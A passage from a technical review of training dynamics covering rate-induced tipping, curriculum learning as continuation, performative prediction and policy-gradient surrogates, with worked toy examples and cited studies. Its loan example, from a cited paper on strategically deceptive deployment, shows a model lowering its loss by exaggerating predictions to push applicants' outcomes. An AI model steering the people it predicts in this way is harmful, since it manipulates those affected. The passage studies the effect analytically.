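The timing of the failure is the main reason to doubt that simple tipping explains it. An abrupt switch is the fastest change possible, yet the networks learned many new labellings before their accuracy dropped. If a single fast change were enough to send a network into a bad basin, the first few switches should have done it. Instead, the damage seems to accumulate. Tipping could still contribute if each switch moved the network to a slightly worse basin until learning failed. Liu and Mou's results show that abruptness matters and are compatible with tipping, but they didn't check whether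 the old minimum survived the change or whether slow and fast runs ended in different basins.

### An experiment that would show tipping

No published work seems to have demonstrated rate-induced tipping in the training of a neural network. Research that combines the two subjects usually uses networks to detect tipping. For example, Nathaniel and colleagues use networks to anticipate tipping in models of ocean circulation, and *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) also predicts tipping in other systems.

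The closest result comes from *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2020), a theoretical analysis of a small "student" network that learns from the outputs of a "teacher" network whose weights keep changing. When the two have the same number of hidden units, the student can match a stationary teacher exactly, with each of its units specialising in one of the teacher's, so a perfect solution exists at every moment. Above a critical drift strength, however, no specialisation is possible, because the teacher's units change too fast for the student to identify them. This is a critical rate in network training, but unlike in the sliding double well, specialisation weakens progressively as the drift approaches its critical strength, and the student stays on a plateau it would have escaped if the teacher's weights were fixed, instead of falling into a competing valley.

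A direct test would train a network through the same change in the landscape at several speeds. The change could be a curriculum that raises the weight $s$ on some of the examples from 0 to 1.

1. Train the network to a minimum at $s=0$. A small penalty on large weights would help to remove flat directions, so that the minimum is a single point.
2. Raise $s$ in tiny increments and let full-batch gradient descent converge at each one. Check that the smallest curvature at the minimum stays above zero, and that halving the increments gives the same sequence of minima. If the minimum vanishes along the way, the path contains a bifurcation and is no use for this test.
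3. Starting from the same saved weights, repeat the path at a range of speeds with the same learning rate and no batch noise. Hold $s$ at 1 afterwards and train every run until it converges. A network that was merely lagging will then catch up.
4. Compare the end points with the minimum from step 2, after matching any hidden units that have swapped places.

If slow runs end at the tracked minimum and fast runs end at a different one, with a definite speed separating them, that would be rate-induced tipping. Halving the learning rate gives a further check, because the critical speed per step should also fall by about half. Batch noise can be added last, and should turn the sharp threshold into a gradual rise with speed in the share of runs that tip.

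A quick first test would be to switch straight from $s=0$ to $s=1$. If the network then descends to a different minimum from the tracked one, some intermediate speed probably marks the boundary between tracking and tipping. If it returns to the tracked minimum, tipping is less likely on that path, but the test can't rule it out because a network has so many dimensions.

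## Do curricula help by changing the loss landscape?

A curriculum always changes the loss landscape, because it changes which examples the loss averages over, but this may not be why curricula help. The original proposal was that easy examples lead the learner into a better basin. Most of the gains researchers have measured since then have simpler explanations. The clearest evidence that a changing loss landscape can improve the final solution comes from a method that doesn't sort examples by difficulty.

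### The continuation claim

Continuation methods are used to minimise functions with many local minima, and chemists have used them to find stable configurations of molecules. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed that a curriculum can work in the same way. The method uses a family of surfaces $C_\lambda(w)$, where $C_1$ is the real training loss and $C_0$ is easier to minimise, usually because it is a heavily smoothed version of $C_1$ without the small dips. It finds a minimum of $C_0$, then gradually raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 while keeping the weights $w$ at a minimum of $C_\lambda$. The hope is that the learner starts in a large valley and stays there as the detail returns.

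A curriculum produces such a family by reweighting examples. If $P(z)$ is the final distribution of examples and $W_\lambda(z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, the distribution at stage $\lambda$ is

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

Bengio and colleagues call this a curriculum if, as $\lambda$ increases, no example's weight falls and the entropy of $Q_\lambda$, a measure of the data's variety, keeps rising. At $\lambda = 1$ every weight is 1, so the loss surface is the ordinary one.

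For a changing loss landscape to improve the final solution, the first surface must be easier to descend than the last. The learner must also follow the minimum as the surface changes, and it can lose the minimum at a fold or by falling too far behind. The path must then end at a better minimum than ordinary training would find, which continuation methods don't guarantee.

Nothing in the definition requires the early surfaces to be smooth. Smoothing replaces the height at $w$ with an average over nearby parameters, whereas a curriculum changes which examples count at the same $w$. Suppose a network with one parameter outputs $w^2$ for one kind of input and $w$ for another. It has one training example of the first kind, with target 1, and two of the second kind, with targets 0 and 2. With half the squared error, the total loss is

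$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w^2-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}w^4 - 2w + \tfrac{5}{2}.$$

This surface has a single valley, at $w=1$. The first example is the easy one because it has zero loss there, while the others have a loss of ½ each. But the easy example's own surface has two valleys, at $-1$ and $1$. A learner that starts at $-0.5$ and trains only on the easy example moves away from the answer, to $-1$, while a learner that trains on all three examples goes straight to $1$. Adding the hard examples later removes the left valley, so the curriculum learner also reaches $1$, but takes longer.

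Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, argue that a good curriculum makes the surface steeper. They replace each example's loss with a utility, $e^{-\text{loss}}$, which the learner maximises. Reweighting the examples adds a term to the average utility that measures how strongly the example weights correlate with the utilities at $w$. If this term is largest at the ordinary optimum, the optimum stays where it is, and its average utility exceeds that of every other point by at least as much as before.

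The assumption fails in the case above, because the easy example fits $-1$ as well as 1. Even where it holds, a bigger difference in height doesn't remove the local optima in between, so the proof doesn't show that a learner will reach the best one.

### Other reasons a curriculum might help

A better test score doesn't show that a learner found a better basin. There are at least three other explanations:

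- *Less gradient noise.* If easy examples give similar gradients, each step is more reliable. This could help even on a surface with one basin, and the gain should shrink with longer training.
- *More useful examples.* A curriculum may leave out mislabelled data or spend more steps on informative data. In that case, the selected data should still help after shuffling.
- *The learning rate.* The order of the data determines which examples the learner sees while its steps are large. A gain from this source should change when the learning rate schedule does.

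If a curriculum instead helps by leading the learner to a better basin, the advantage should remain after learners trained with and without the curriculum have converged on the same final surface. A better basin can't explain a gain on a convex surface, which has no separate basins.

### Experiments with images

Bengio and colleagues' best evidence that a curriculum leads to a better basin comes from an experiment with simple shapes. A network with three hidden layers learned to classify small images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy training set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks trained for at most 256 epochs (passes through a training set). Runs differed in when they switched from the easy set to the full one, from 0 to 128 epochs in. Over 20 random starts, the latest switch gave the best results. Networks that trained on both sets together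 did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone don't explain the gain.

Bengio and colleagues inferred that the curriculum had led to different local minima. However, they stopped training when the validation error was lowest, which doesn't guarantee that the network had reached a minimum. The switch was also abrupt, so no network followed a minimum through a gradual deformation. In another of their experiments, a linear classifier's error fell from 17.1% to 16.3% when it trained only on examples that fell on the correct side of the ideal boundary. A better basin can't explain that improvement because the classifier's loss was convex.

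Hacohen and Weinshall ranked photographs by how confidently a classifier built on a large pre-trained network could label them, then began training on the easiest and gradually added harder ones. They noticed that starting with a small training set has a similar effect to raising the learning rate, which an earlier study from Weinshall's group had not taken into account. This time they tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, or chose a pacing rule that made retuning unnecessary. Curricula still sped up learning and raised final accuracy in six test cases, although the gain was smaller with a larger network. In the case they studied most closely, adding photographs in random order did about as well as ordinary training.

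Hacohen and Weinshall also measured gradients in a network that had already trained without a curriculum. The gradients of easy images varied much less than those of a random sample, which supports the noise explanation. The average gradient of the easy images also pointed in a different direction from the average over all the images. They take this difference in direction as a sign that the curriculum steers the network towards different minima, but a difference measured at one point in the landscape doesn't show which minimum the network would reach with or without the curriculum.

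Their curricula fixed the ranking before training. When they ranked images by the current network's own loss instead, accuracy fell. (A ranking of this kind makes the surface depend on the learner, as do reinforcement learning methods that choose prompts by the model's own success rate.)

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 models to find out when the order of training examples matters. Their main test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, each with the easiest images first, the hardest first, or a random order. Many of these schedules beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck. When they also selected the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, no order was significantly better than ordinary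 training.

Order mattered when training was short. Easy-first training gave no benefit at 17,600 steps, but it helped at 1,760 and helped more at 352. At 352 steps, a growing training set in random order also beat ordinary training. Because the advantage disappears with more training, these curricula seem more likely to speed up learning than to lead to a better basin.

Easy-first training also helped by a wide margin when 20% to 80% of the labels were scrambled. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images. The loss surface in those runs never became the full training loss, so the benefit came from filtering the data, not from continuation.

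### A solvable model with one basin

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) examines separately whether a curriculum speeds up learning and whether it leads to a better final solution. A single-layer student network learns to reproduce the labels of a teacher network that uses only half of its inputs. The student therefore has to learn which inputs to ignore and how to weight the others. The irrelevant inputs are zero in easy examples and vary at random in hard ones.

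When the student sees each example once, Saglietti and colleagues can calculate its average path exactly for very large networks. With well-chosen settings, easy-first training learns faster than a random order but improves the final accuracy only modestly. With large initial weights, hard-first training can work better, which may help explain why earlier experiments gave conflicting results.

The result changes when the student trains to convergence on the easy examples and then on the hard ones. The loss in this version is convex and has a single minimum, so the second stage ends in the same place wherever it starts, and the easy stage has no lasting effect.

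Saglietti and colleagues restore an effect by adding a penalty to the second stage:

$$\frac{k}{2}\,\lVert w - w_1\rVert^2,$$

where $w_1$ is the solution from the first stage and $k$ is the strength of the pull towards it. With this penalty and well-tuned settings, the curriculum improves test accuracy more than it did when the student saw each example once. The gain is largest when few of the inputs matter. A single-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images placed beside irrelevant pictures also benefited.

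This gain depends on the landscape because the penalty moves the minimum towards what the student learned from the easy examples. It isn't continuation, since the surface still has only one minimum.

### Oscillating class weights

In *Tilting the playing field*, Ruiz-García, Zhang and colleagues (2021) changed the loss surface repeatedly instead of deforming it once. They gave each class of images its own weight in the loss. Over $T$ steps, one class's weight rose steadily from 1 to a peak $A$ and fell back to 1, and then the next class's weight did the same. They rescaled the weights at every step to keep their sum constant. With ten classes and $A = 50$, the emphasised class counted about 8.5 times as much as usual at the peak, and each of the others about 0.17 times.

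If the network can fit all its training data, changing the loss weights doesn't move the global minima as long as the weights stay positive. No example's loss can be negative, so a solution that brings every loss to zero is always a global minimum. The oscillation changes the slopes, ridges and other valleys around these solutions.

On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network fitted nearly all its training data with or without oscillations. Oscillations with $A$ near 50 and $T$ near 100 steps raised its validation accuracy from about 0.73 to 0.79, averaged over 30 random starts. The oscillations stopped at epoch 600 of 700, so all the networks finished training on the ordinary loss surface. Many solutions fitted the training data, and the oscillations had therefore changed which one the network reached.

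A smaller experiment shows how this can happen. A network with 100 hidden units had to separate three interleaved spirals of points. With fixed weights, it reached only about 0.65 accuracy on both training and validation data. When the weights oscillated suitably, its training accuracy was nearly perfect and its validation accuracy was about 0.9. Training used full-batch gradient descent, so reduced batch noise can't explain the improvement.

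The network's valley sinks and widens while a class's weight is rising, then rises and narrows as the weight falls. During this narrowing, the loss can increase even though every step follows the gradient downhill. Once the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, the limit for stable steps in a bowl, the network starts to bounce between the valley's walls. Further instabilities follow as the curvature in other directions crosses the same threshold. The bouncing carries the network to other parts of the surface, and in one run, after ten oscillations, it had found a valley wide enough to stay stable.

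Ruiz-García and colleagues checked this account by varying the learning rate $r$. The curvature at which bouncing began scaled roughly as $r^{-0.9}$, close to the predicted $r^{-1}$. The mechanism differs from continuation because the network benefits from leaving its valley instead of following it. It also overlaps with the learning-rate explanation, since a narrower valley and a larger step cause the same instability. Comparing oscillating weights with fixed weights plus occasional bursts of a higher learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

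However, Ruiz-García and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement on a Wide Residual Network, a larger standard architecture. They suggest that the oscillations may interact badly with batch normalisation, that the loss surface may already have been well conditioned, or that 200 epochs with large batches may have provided too few steps. They haven't tested these explanations.

### Data order in language models

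Wu and colleagues chose short training and noisy labels partly to imitate the training of large language models, which typically see much of their text only once. Curricula might therefore help more in pretraining, the first and longest phase of that training, than on standard image datasets.

Some recent curricula have produced large gains, at least when data is scarce. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders text by its estimated influence on the model. It reports improvements over random order of up to 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa models and 4.62 for Llama models. Some of these curricula caused severe spikes in training loss, but the spikes did not correlate significantly with performance on later tests, so a smooth descent doesn't seem necessary for a good result.

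*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of choosing data from the effect of ordering it. In three cases where a curriculum did best partway through training, the researchers shuffled the data used up to that point and trained a new model on it. The new models beat ordinary training on the full data, so part of the gain came from leaving out the hardest text. The ordered versions did better still, so order also helped, but this comparison can't show whether it helped through a better basin, less noise or the learning rate.

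*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares random ordering of the training text with three orderings based on linguistic difficulty. Random ordering produced noisier gradients in the smaller models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. The models went through the same sequence of training phases under every ordering, which gives no sign that curricula lead models along a new route through the loss landscape. The study can't isolate the effect of difficulty, however, because sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw text from different sources.

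The best time for good data also depends on what the optimiser retains. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on its training data as a function of when that data appeared in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained several models, placing the same high-quality text in a different tenth of each run. The best place for it was where this loss curve was lowest, which can be well before the end if the learning rate drops in steps. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, the curve's shape depended mainly on how quickly later updates replace the effects of earlier ones. Runs with different learning rates or batch sizes had identical curves when this timescale matched.

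### Late data and a falling learning rate

Many developers save their best data for the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is also falling, so a drop in loss credited to the data may have been caused by the learning rate. In the final 10% of its run, *MiniLingua* (2025) lowered the learning rate to zero and raised the share of high-quality data to 30%. Loss then dropped sharply, which the paper attributes to the data.

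But a cut in the learning rate can by itself cause a sudden drop in the loss, because smaller steps let the learner settle closer to the valley floor. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses a picture in which a river runs along that floor. Large steps carry the learner downstream, but this progress shows up in the loss only when the steps shrink.

An experiment has to vary the two effects independently to separate them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) did this with four configurations. Two used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over most of training, and two held the rate constant until a decay over the final 10%. One of each pair also received more curated data during that final 10%. The late decay with curated data gave the best average score, 38.10. Curated data made the score slightly worse under the cosine schedule. The report suggests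 that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new data.

The most thorough test is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), with over 250 runs. Its main model has 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion tokens of mixed web and mathematical text. The researchers fixed mathematics at 10%, 25% or about 48% of the second phase and varied when in that phase it appeared.

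The best data schedule depended on the learning rate. When the rate stayed constant, saving all the mathematics for a final block gave the lowest loss on mathematics. When the rate fell throughout the second phase, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better. The same reversal occurred in a model with 3 billion parameters. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the decay began, keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only near the end gave the best results.

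A model with one bowl is enough to explain the reversal. Let $r(t)$ be the learning rate and $q(t)$ the share of mathematics at time $t$. The amount of training on mathematics after time $s$, weighted by the size of the steps, is

$$R(s) = \int_s^T r(t)\,q(t)\,dt.$$

In a direction of curvature $a$ that only mathematics trains, training multiplies the loss from the learner's initial error by $e^{-2aR(0)}$. Later training on mathematics multiplies the loss added by noise at time $s$ by $e^{-2aR(s)}$.

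With a constant learning rate, $R(0)$ is the same for every schedule that uses all the mathematics. Putting the mathematics in a final block is then best, because it leaves the most training on mathematics after any given moment and so removes the most noise. If the rate falls steadily to zero and mathematics is 10% of the data, spreading it evenly makes $R(0)$ ten times larger than saving it for the end, which can outweigh the extra noise that spreading leaves.

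In these experiments, the researchers also compared a steady increase in the share of mathematics with an abrupt switch. When the learning rate began to fall as the mathematics arrived, the abrupt switch gave lower losses on both mathematics and web text. The comparison is rough, because the gradual version had to start earlier to use the same amount of mathematics and so had a longer learning-rate decay. Still, gradual change is central to the continuation account, and it brought no advantage in loss here.

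The gradual increase did have another benefit in the larger model, which sends each token to a few of the 64 specialised subnetworks in each layer. An abrupt switch caused a sharp spike in the penalty for uneven use of these subnetworks, while a gradual increase largely avoided it. With a constant learning rate, the gradual schedule also gave this model a somewhat lower loss, possibly because it kept the use of the subnetworks more even.

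## What does training settle on when the learner changes its own data?

After a curriculum ends, the learner descends a fixed surface. When the learner's own parameters determine the data, the surface keeps moving as long as those parameters keep changing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative prediction. One of their examples is a bank whose interest rates help cause the defaults it predicts.

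Here $H(w,u)$ is the average loss of a model $w$ on the data that the deployed model $u$ produces. There are two natural candidates for the best model:

- A *stable point* is a model that is best for the data it produces. If $u$ is stable, the minimum of $H(w,u)$ over $w$ is at $u$ itself, so retraining changes nothing.
- The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss after the data have responded to it. It minimises the performative risk, $H(w,w)$.

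Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, picture $H$ as a surface above a plane with axes $w$ and $u$. The performative risk is the slice along the diagonal, where $w = u$, and the optimum is the lowest point of that slice. A stable point is also on the diagonal, but it is the lowest point of the slice through it with $u$ held fixed. Retraining a model on the data it produces shows whether it is stable, but checking that it is optimal would require knowing how every other model would do on its own data.

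### A seller who moves the price

Suppose a seller brings $w$ units to market at a cost of $w^2/2$ and sells them at price $z$. The loss is the negative of the profit:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - zw.$$

The more people see of the product, the more they want it, so the average price is $1 + bu$ when the seller is known to supply $u$ units. Then

$$H(w,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - (1+bu)\,w.$$

For a fixed $u$, this is a bowl with its bottom at $1+bu$. Each time the seller retrains, they move to the bottom and then wait for the price to respond. With $b = 0.25$ and a starting quantity of 0, the quantities are 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, converging to the stable point at $1/(1-b) \approx 1.33$.

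The performative risk is $(\tfrac{1}{2}-b)w^2 - w$. For $b$ below ½, its minimum is at $w = 1/(1-2b)$. When $b = 0.25$, the minimum is at $w = 2$, where the loss is $-1$, compared with about $-0.89$ at the stable point.

Retraining never finds the optimum, a supply of 2, because moving toward it raises the loss on the current surface. At the stable point, the price is 1.33, and supplying 2 units at that price would raise the loss to $-0.67$. The price rises to 1.5 only after the seller has moved to 2, and the loss then falls to $-1$. If the seller then retrains, the best response to a price of 1.5 is to supply 1.5 units, and further retraining brings the supply back to 1.33.

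A seller who takes small gradient steps and lets the price respond after each one ends at the same place. The slope of the frozen surface at the seller's position is $(1-b)w - 1$, and that of the performative risk is $(1-2b)w - 1$. The difference, $-bw$, is the effect of the seller's quantity on the price, which a gradient computed on fixed data leaves out.

### When retraining converges

In the seller's case, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by $b$. It therefore converges when $b$ is between $-1$ and 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version with three constants:

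- $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves when the deployed parameters move by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how much the gradient changes when a data point or the parameters move by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction.

If two deployed models are one unit apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gradients of the two surfaces differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$ at any point. If both surfaces have a curvature of at least $\gamma$, their minima are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ apart. When this ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge to a single stable point.

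Without these conditions, there may be no stable point. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real example of such a sudden response. In Wisconsin public schools, students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it, because schools often use such cutoffs to decide who gets help.

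Their remedy is to draw the model at random from a mixture instead of settling on a single one. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced. Farina and Perdomo prove that, however the data respond, the models a learner passes through form a stable mixture if its regret per step, measured against the best single model for the whole run, shrinks to zero. In the alternating example, regret per step doesn't shrink to zero if the learner retrains on only the latest outcome. If it trains on all outcomes so far, its prediction is their average, which settles near ½ while the outcomes keep alternating. The standard methods with this guarantee need a convex loss, so the result doesn't carry over directly to deep networks.

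*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding a single stable model in many dimensions can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This is true even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model, if the parameters must stay in a box.

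A penalty on large parameters can also make retraining converge. If the seller's loss includes the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, retraining moves from $u$ to $(1+bu)/(1+k)$ and converges whenever $|b|$ is below $1+k$. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that the result is meaningful even when the response is strong, because it preserves the direction of the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful stable points. Both claims hold for the seller when $b=2$ and $k=2$. Retraining converges to 1, which has the same sign as the fixed part of the price, but the stable point of the original loss is $-1$.

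Hardt also shows that in a linear model two rounds of retraining are enough to estimate the response. The seller's first three quantities, 0, 1 and 1.25, differ by 1 and then by 0.25, so $b = 0.25/1 = 0.25$. The seller could then go straight to the stable point or, using the formula above, to the optimum. Noise makes the estimate less reliable, and the estimate can fail if the market is also changing for other reasons.

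### A cost that no gradient sees

Suppose the seller also pays a charge of $z^2/2$, which depends only on the price. On a frozen surface, this adds a constant. Every gradient is the same as before, retraining goes through the same quantities, and the stable point is still at 1.33. But the loss is now $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$, and if the variance of the price is fixed, the performative risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big((1-b)w - 1\big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

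Its minimum is at $1/(1-b)$, so the optimum now coincides with the stable point. The two problems have the same gradients on every snapshot landscape but different optima, because the optimum depends on the snapshots' relative heights as well as their shapes.

The two points can differ even with squared error. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues to loans. There are two equally common types of applicant, and the lender's model predicts that they repay with probabilities $\tfrac{1}{2}+w$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}-w$. The true probabilities are $\tfrac{1}{2} \pm (m + eu)$, where $m$ is the original difference between the types and $e$ is the strength of the response to the deployed model.

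With $m=0.2$ and $e=0.25$, the stable model predicts that 77% of the better type will repay, and 77% do. The optimal model predicts 90%, but only 80% repay. The optimal model still has the lower mean squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, because its exaggerated prediction pushes applicants towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A model can therefore lower its performative risk by changing people's outcomes as well as by predicting them accurately.

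### Can a stable point be the worst choice?

In Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), *Outside the Echo Chamber*, there is an example in which the only stable point maximises the performative risk. It is the seller's problem without the fixed part of the price, so that

$$H(w,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - buw, \qquad H(w,w) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-b\right)w^2.$$

The stable point is 0. For $b$ between ½ and 1, retraining converges to it, although 0 is the top of an upside-down bowl.

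With $b=0.75$ and $w$ limited to between $-10$ and 10, a learner at 10 has a loss of $-25$, the lowest possible once the data have adjusted to the learner. If the data stayed fixed, moving to 7.5 would reduce the loss to about $-28$. But the data change after the move, and the loss rises to about $-14$. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the current data but leaves the learner with a higher loss after the data change, until the learner reaches 0, where the loss is 0.

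Perdomo and colleagues had already proved that the stable point and the optimum are close together when the data respond weakly. The distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the seller's original problem, the gap closes quickly as $b$ falls:

| Response $b$ | Stable point | Loss there | Optimum | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
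| 0.4 | 1.67 | −1.39 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | −0.89 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −0.62 | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | −0.51 | 1.02 | −0.51 |

The two results don't contradict each other, because in the upside-down bowl $L$ is 10 and the bound is 15, which is too loose to be useful for two points that both lie within 10 of the origin. Miller and colleagues also prove that, under an extra condition on how the data shift, the performative risk is convex if $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma/2\beta$. Retraining converges for $\varepsilon$ up to twice that value, but between the two limits its convergence is not evidence that the result is good.

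### When there is no surface at all

With one parameter, the seller's small gradient steps follow a fixed surface, $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)w^2 - w$, whose slope is $(1-b)w-1$. A learner descending this surface would behave exactly as the seller does, although the surface is neither a snapshot nor the performative risk. Such a surface exists for any continuous update of a single parameter, because adding up the slopes from left to right produces one.

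With two parameters, adding up the slopes along different routes can give different heights for the same point. The test is the symmetry condition that most gene networks fail. Let $G(w)$ be the gradient of $H(w,u)$ in $w$, evaluated at $u=w$, and let its Jacobian be the matrix of derivatives $\partial G_i/\partial w_j$. If $G$ is the gradient of some surface, this matrix is symmetric. The converse also holds in a region without holes, as *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) states. For a learner that moves its own surface, the Jacobian has two parts:

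$$\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} + \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial u_j}.$$

The first part is the curvature of the frozen surface, which is always symmetric. The second part comes from how the data respond, and Li and Wai (2024) point out in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* that it can be asymmetric even in a simple linear case.

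Suppose the seller has two products. The first raises demand for the second, but the second replaces the first. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are quantities relative to some baseline, let the average prices be $-\tfrac{1}{2}u_2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}u_1$, also relative to a baseline. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2) - z_1w_1 - z_2w_2$, and

$$G = \left(w_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}w_2,\;\; w_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}w_1\right).$$

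The two cross-derivatives are ½ and $-½$, so no surface has this gradient. If one did, its height would drop by about 3.14 over one anticlockwise trip around a circle of radius 1, because the update $-G$ always has a component of ½ along the path. But the trip ends where it began, so the height there would have to be the same as at the start.

The learner still spirals in to the stable point at the origin. As in Rand and colleagues' models of cells, a height (here, the distance from the origin) falls along every path, although the motion doesn't take the steepest way down.

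If each product also supports its own price, even that is lost. Let the average prices be $u_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_2$ and $u_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}u_1$. Then $G = (\tfrac{1}{2}w_2, -\tfrac{1}{2}w_1)$, which is at right angles to the line from the origin. With very small steps, the learner circles the origin forever, so no height can keep falling along its path. Each snapshot is a round bowl, and the learner always heads straight for the bottom, but the bottom keeps moving around the origin ahead of it. Steps of finite size make the learner spiral outwards, and each full retraining increases its distance from the origin by about 12%.

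Because the learner has no fixed loss surface, Li and Wai track its descent on the loss for its current data and limit how much that loss can change when the data respond. For losses with many minima, including those of neural networks, they prove that SGD approaches a point where the gradient, computed on the data that point produces, is nearly zero. The remaining error grows with the noise and with how strongly the data respond, and it shrinks if the learner takes several steps between deployments. Their proof requires the loss either to be bounded or to change at a limited rate with the data, and the two-product example meets neither condition.

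Updates without a surface also occur in practice. In policy distillation, a student network learns to copy a teacher's choice of actions, often in situations that the student's own play produced. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) proves that the usual update is not the gradient of any function. The update still converges to the teacher's behaviour if the student has separate parameters for every situation and learns only from the teacher. But when Czarnecki and colleagues added rewards to a small game and made the student use one parameter in two situations that the teacher could tell apart, the student's two parameters went round a closed curve. They note that people training networks often hide such problems by lowering the learning rate or stopping early.

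Czarnecki and colleagues restore a surface by adding the missing part of the gradient, which is the effect of the student's parameters on the situations it encounters. Policy-gradient methods rely on a similar term. The student can estimate this term because it can compute the probability of each of its actions. A bank doesn't know how its customers will respond to a new model, so it would have to estimate that response before it could use gradient descent on the performative risk.

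## Does on-policy reinforcement learning move its own landscape?

On-policy reinforcement learning changes its own data, but usually not the landscape it is meant to climb. If the environment's rules and rewards stay the same, each setting of the policy's parameters has a definite expected return, regardless of when the agent adopts it or what the agent did before. The expected return is therefore a fixed function of the parameters, like an ordinary loss landscape except that it is maximized. The agent's experience changes between updates, and so does the local approximation to the return that many algorithms build from that experience.

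Suppose a robot starts at the first of two positions in a corridor. It earns a reward of 1 if it steps forward once and then stops, and nothing otherwise. The two positions look the same to it, so its policy has one parameter, the probability $p$ of stepping forward. The expected return is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$. This landscape stays fixed while the robot collects different data as $p$ changes. At $p = 0.1$ it reaches the second position in a tenth of its attempts, and at $p = 0.9$ in nine-tenths.

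### The surrogate

The advantage $A_u(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $u$, compared with following $u$ from the start. In other words, it is the average of $r + \gamma v(s') - v(s)$, where $v$ is the value function of $u$. If we add up the discounted advantages along the path of a new policy $w$, the values of all the later states cancel. What remains is the new policy's return minus the old one's:

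$$J(w) = J(u) + \sum_s \rho_w(s)\sum_a \pi_w(a|s)\,A_u(s,a).$$

Here $\pi_w(a|s)$ is the probability of the action, and $\rho_w(s)$ counts the new policy's visits to each state, with later visits discounted. An agent that has only run the old policy doesn't know $\rho_w$. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore use the old policy's visits instead, which gives the surrogate

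$$L(w,u) = J(u) + \sum_s \rho_u(s)\sum_a \pi_w(a|s)\,A_u(s,a).$$

The error in the surrogate is the sum over states of the change in visits times the new policy's average advantage. Both factors are zero when $w = u$, because the visits don't change and a policy has no average advantage over itself. For a small step, each factor is roughly proportional to the step size, so the error is roughly proportional to the square of the step size. The surrogate and the return therefore have the same height and gradient at the current policy.

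For the robot, with $u$ as the old probability of stepping forward, the surrogate is

$$L(p,u) = (1-2u)\,p + u^2.$$

This is the tangent to the hill at $u$, and it lies above the hill by $(p-u)^2$. At $u = 0.4$ the return is 0.24. Moving to 0.5 raises the surrogate to 0.26 and the return to 0.25. Moving to 1 raises the surrogate to 0.36, but the return falls to zero because the robot never stops. If the robot moves to 0.6 and collects new data, the tangent slopes the other way, but the hill doesn't change.

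In on-policy reinforcement learning, the advantages already include the consequences of each action, so the gradient leaves nothing out to first order. The seller's gradient in the previous section was computed on frozen data, so it left out the seller's effect on the price.

### How far can a policy move on old data?

Schulman and colleagues bound the error. Rewritten for rewards instead of costs, their result is

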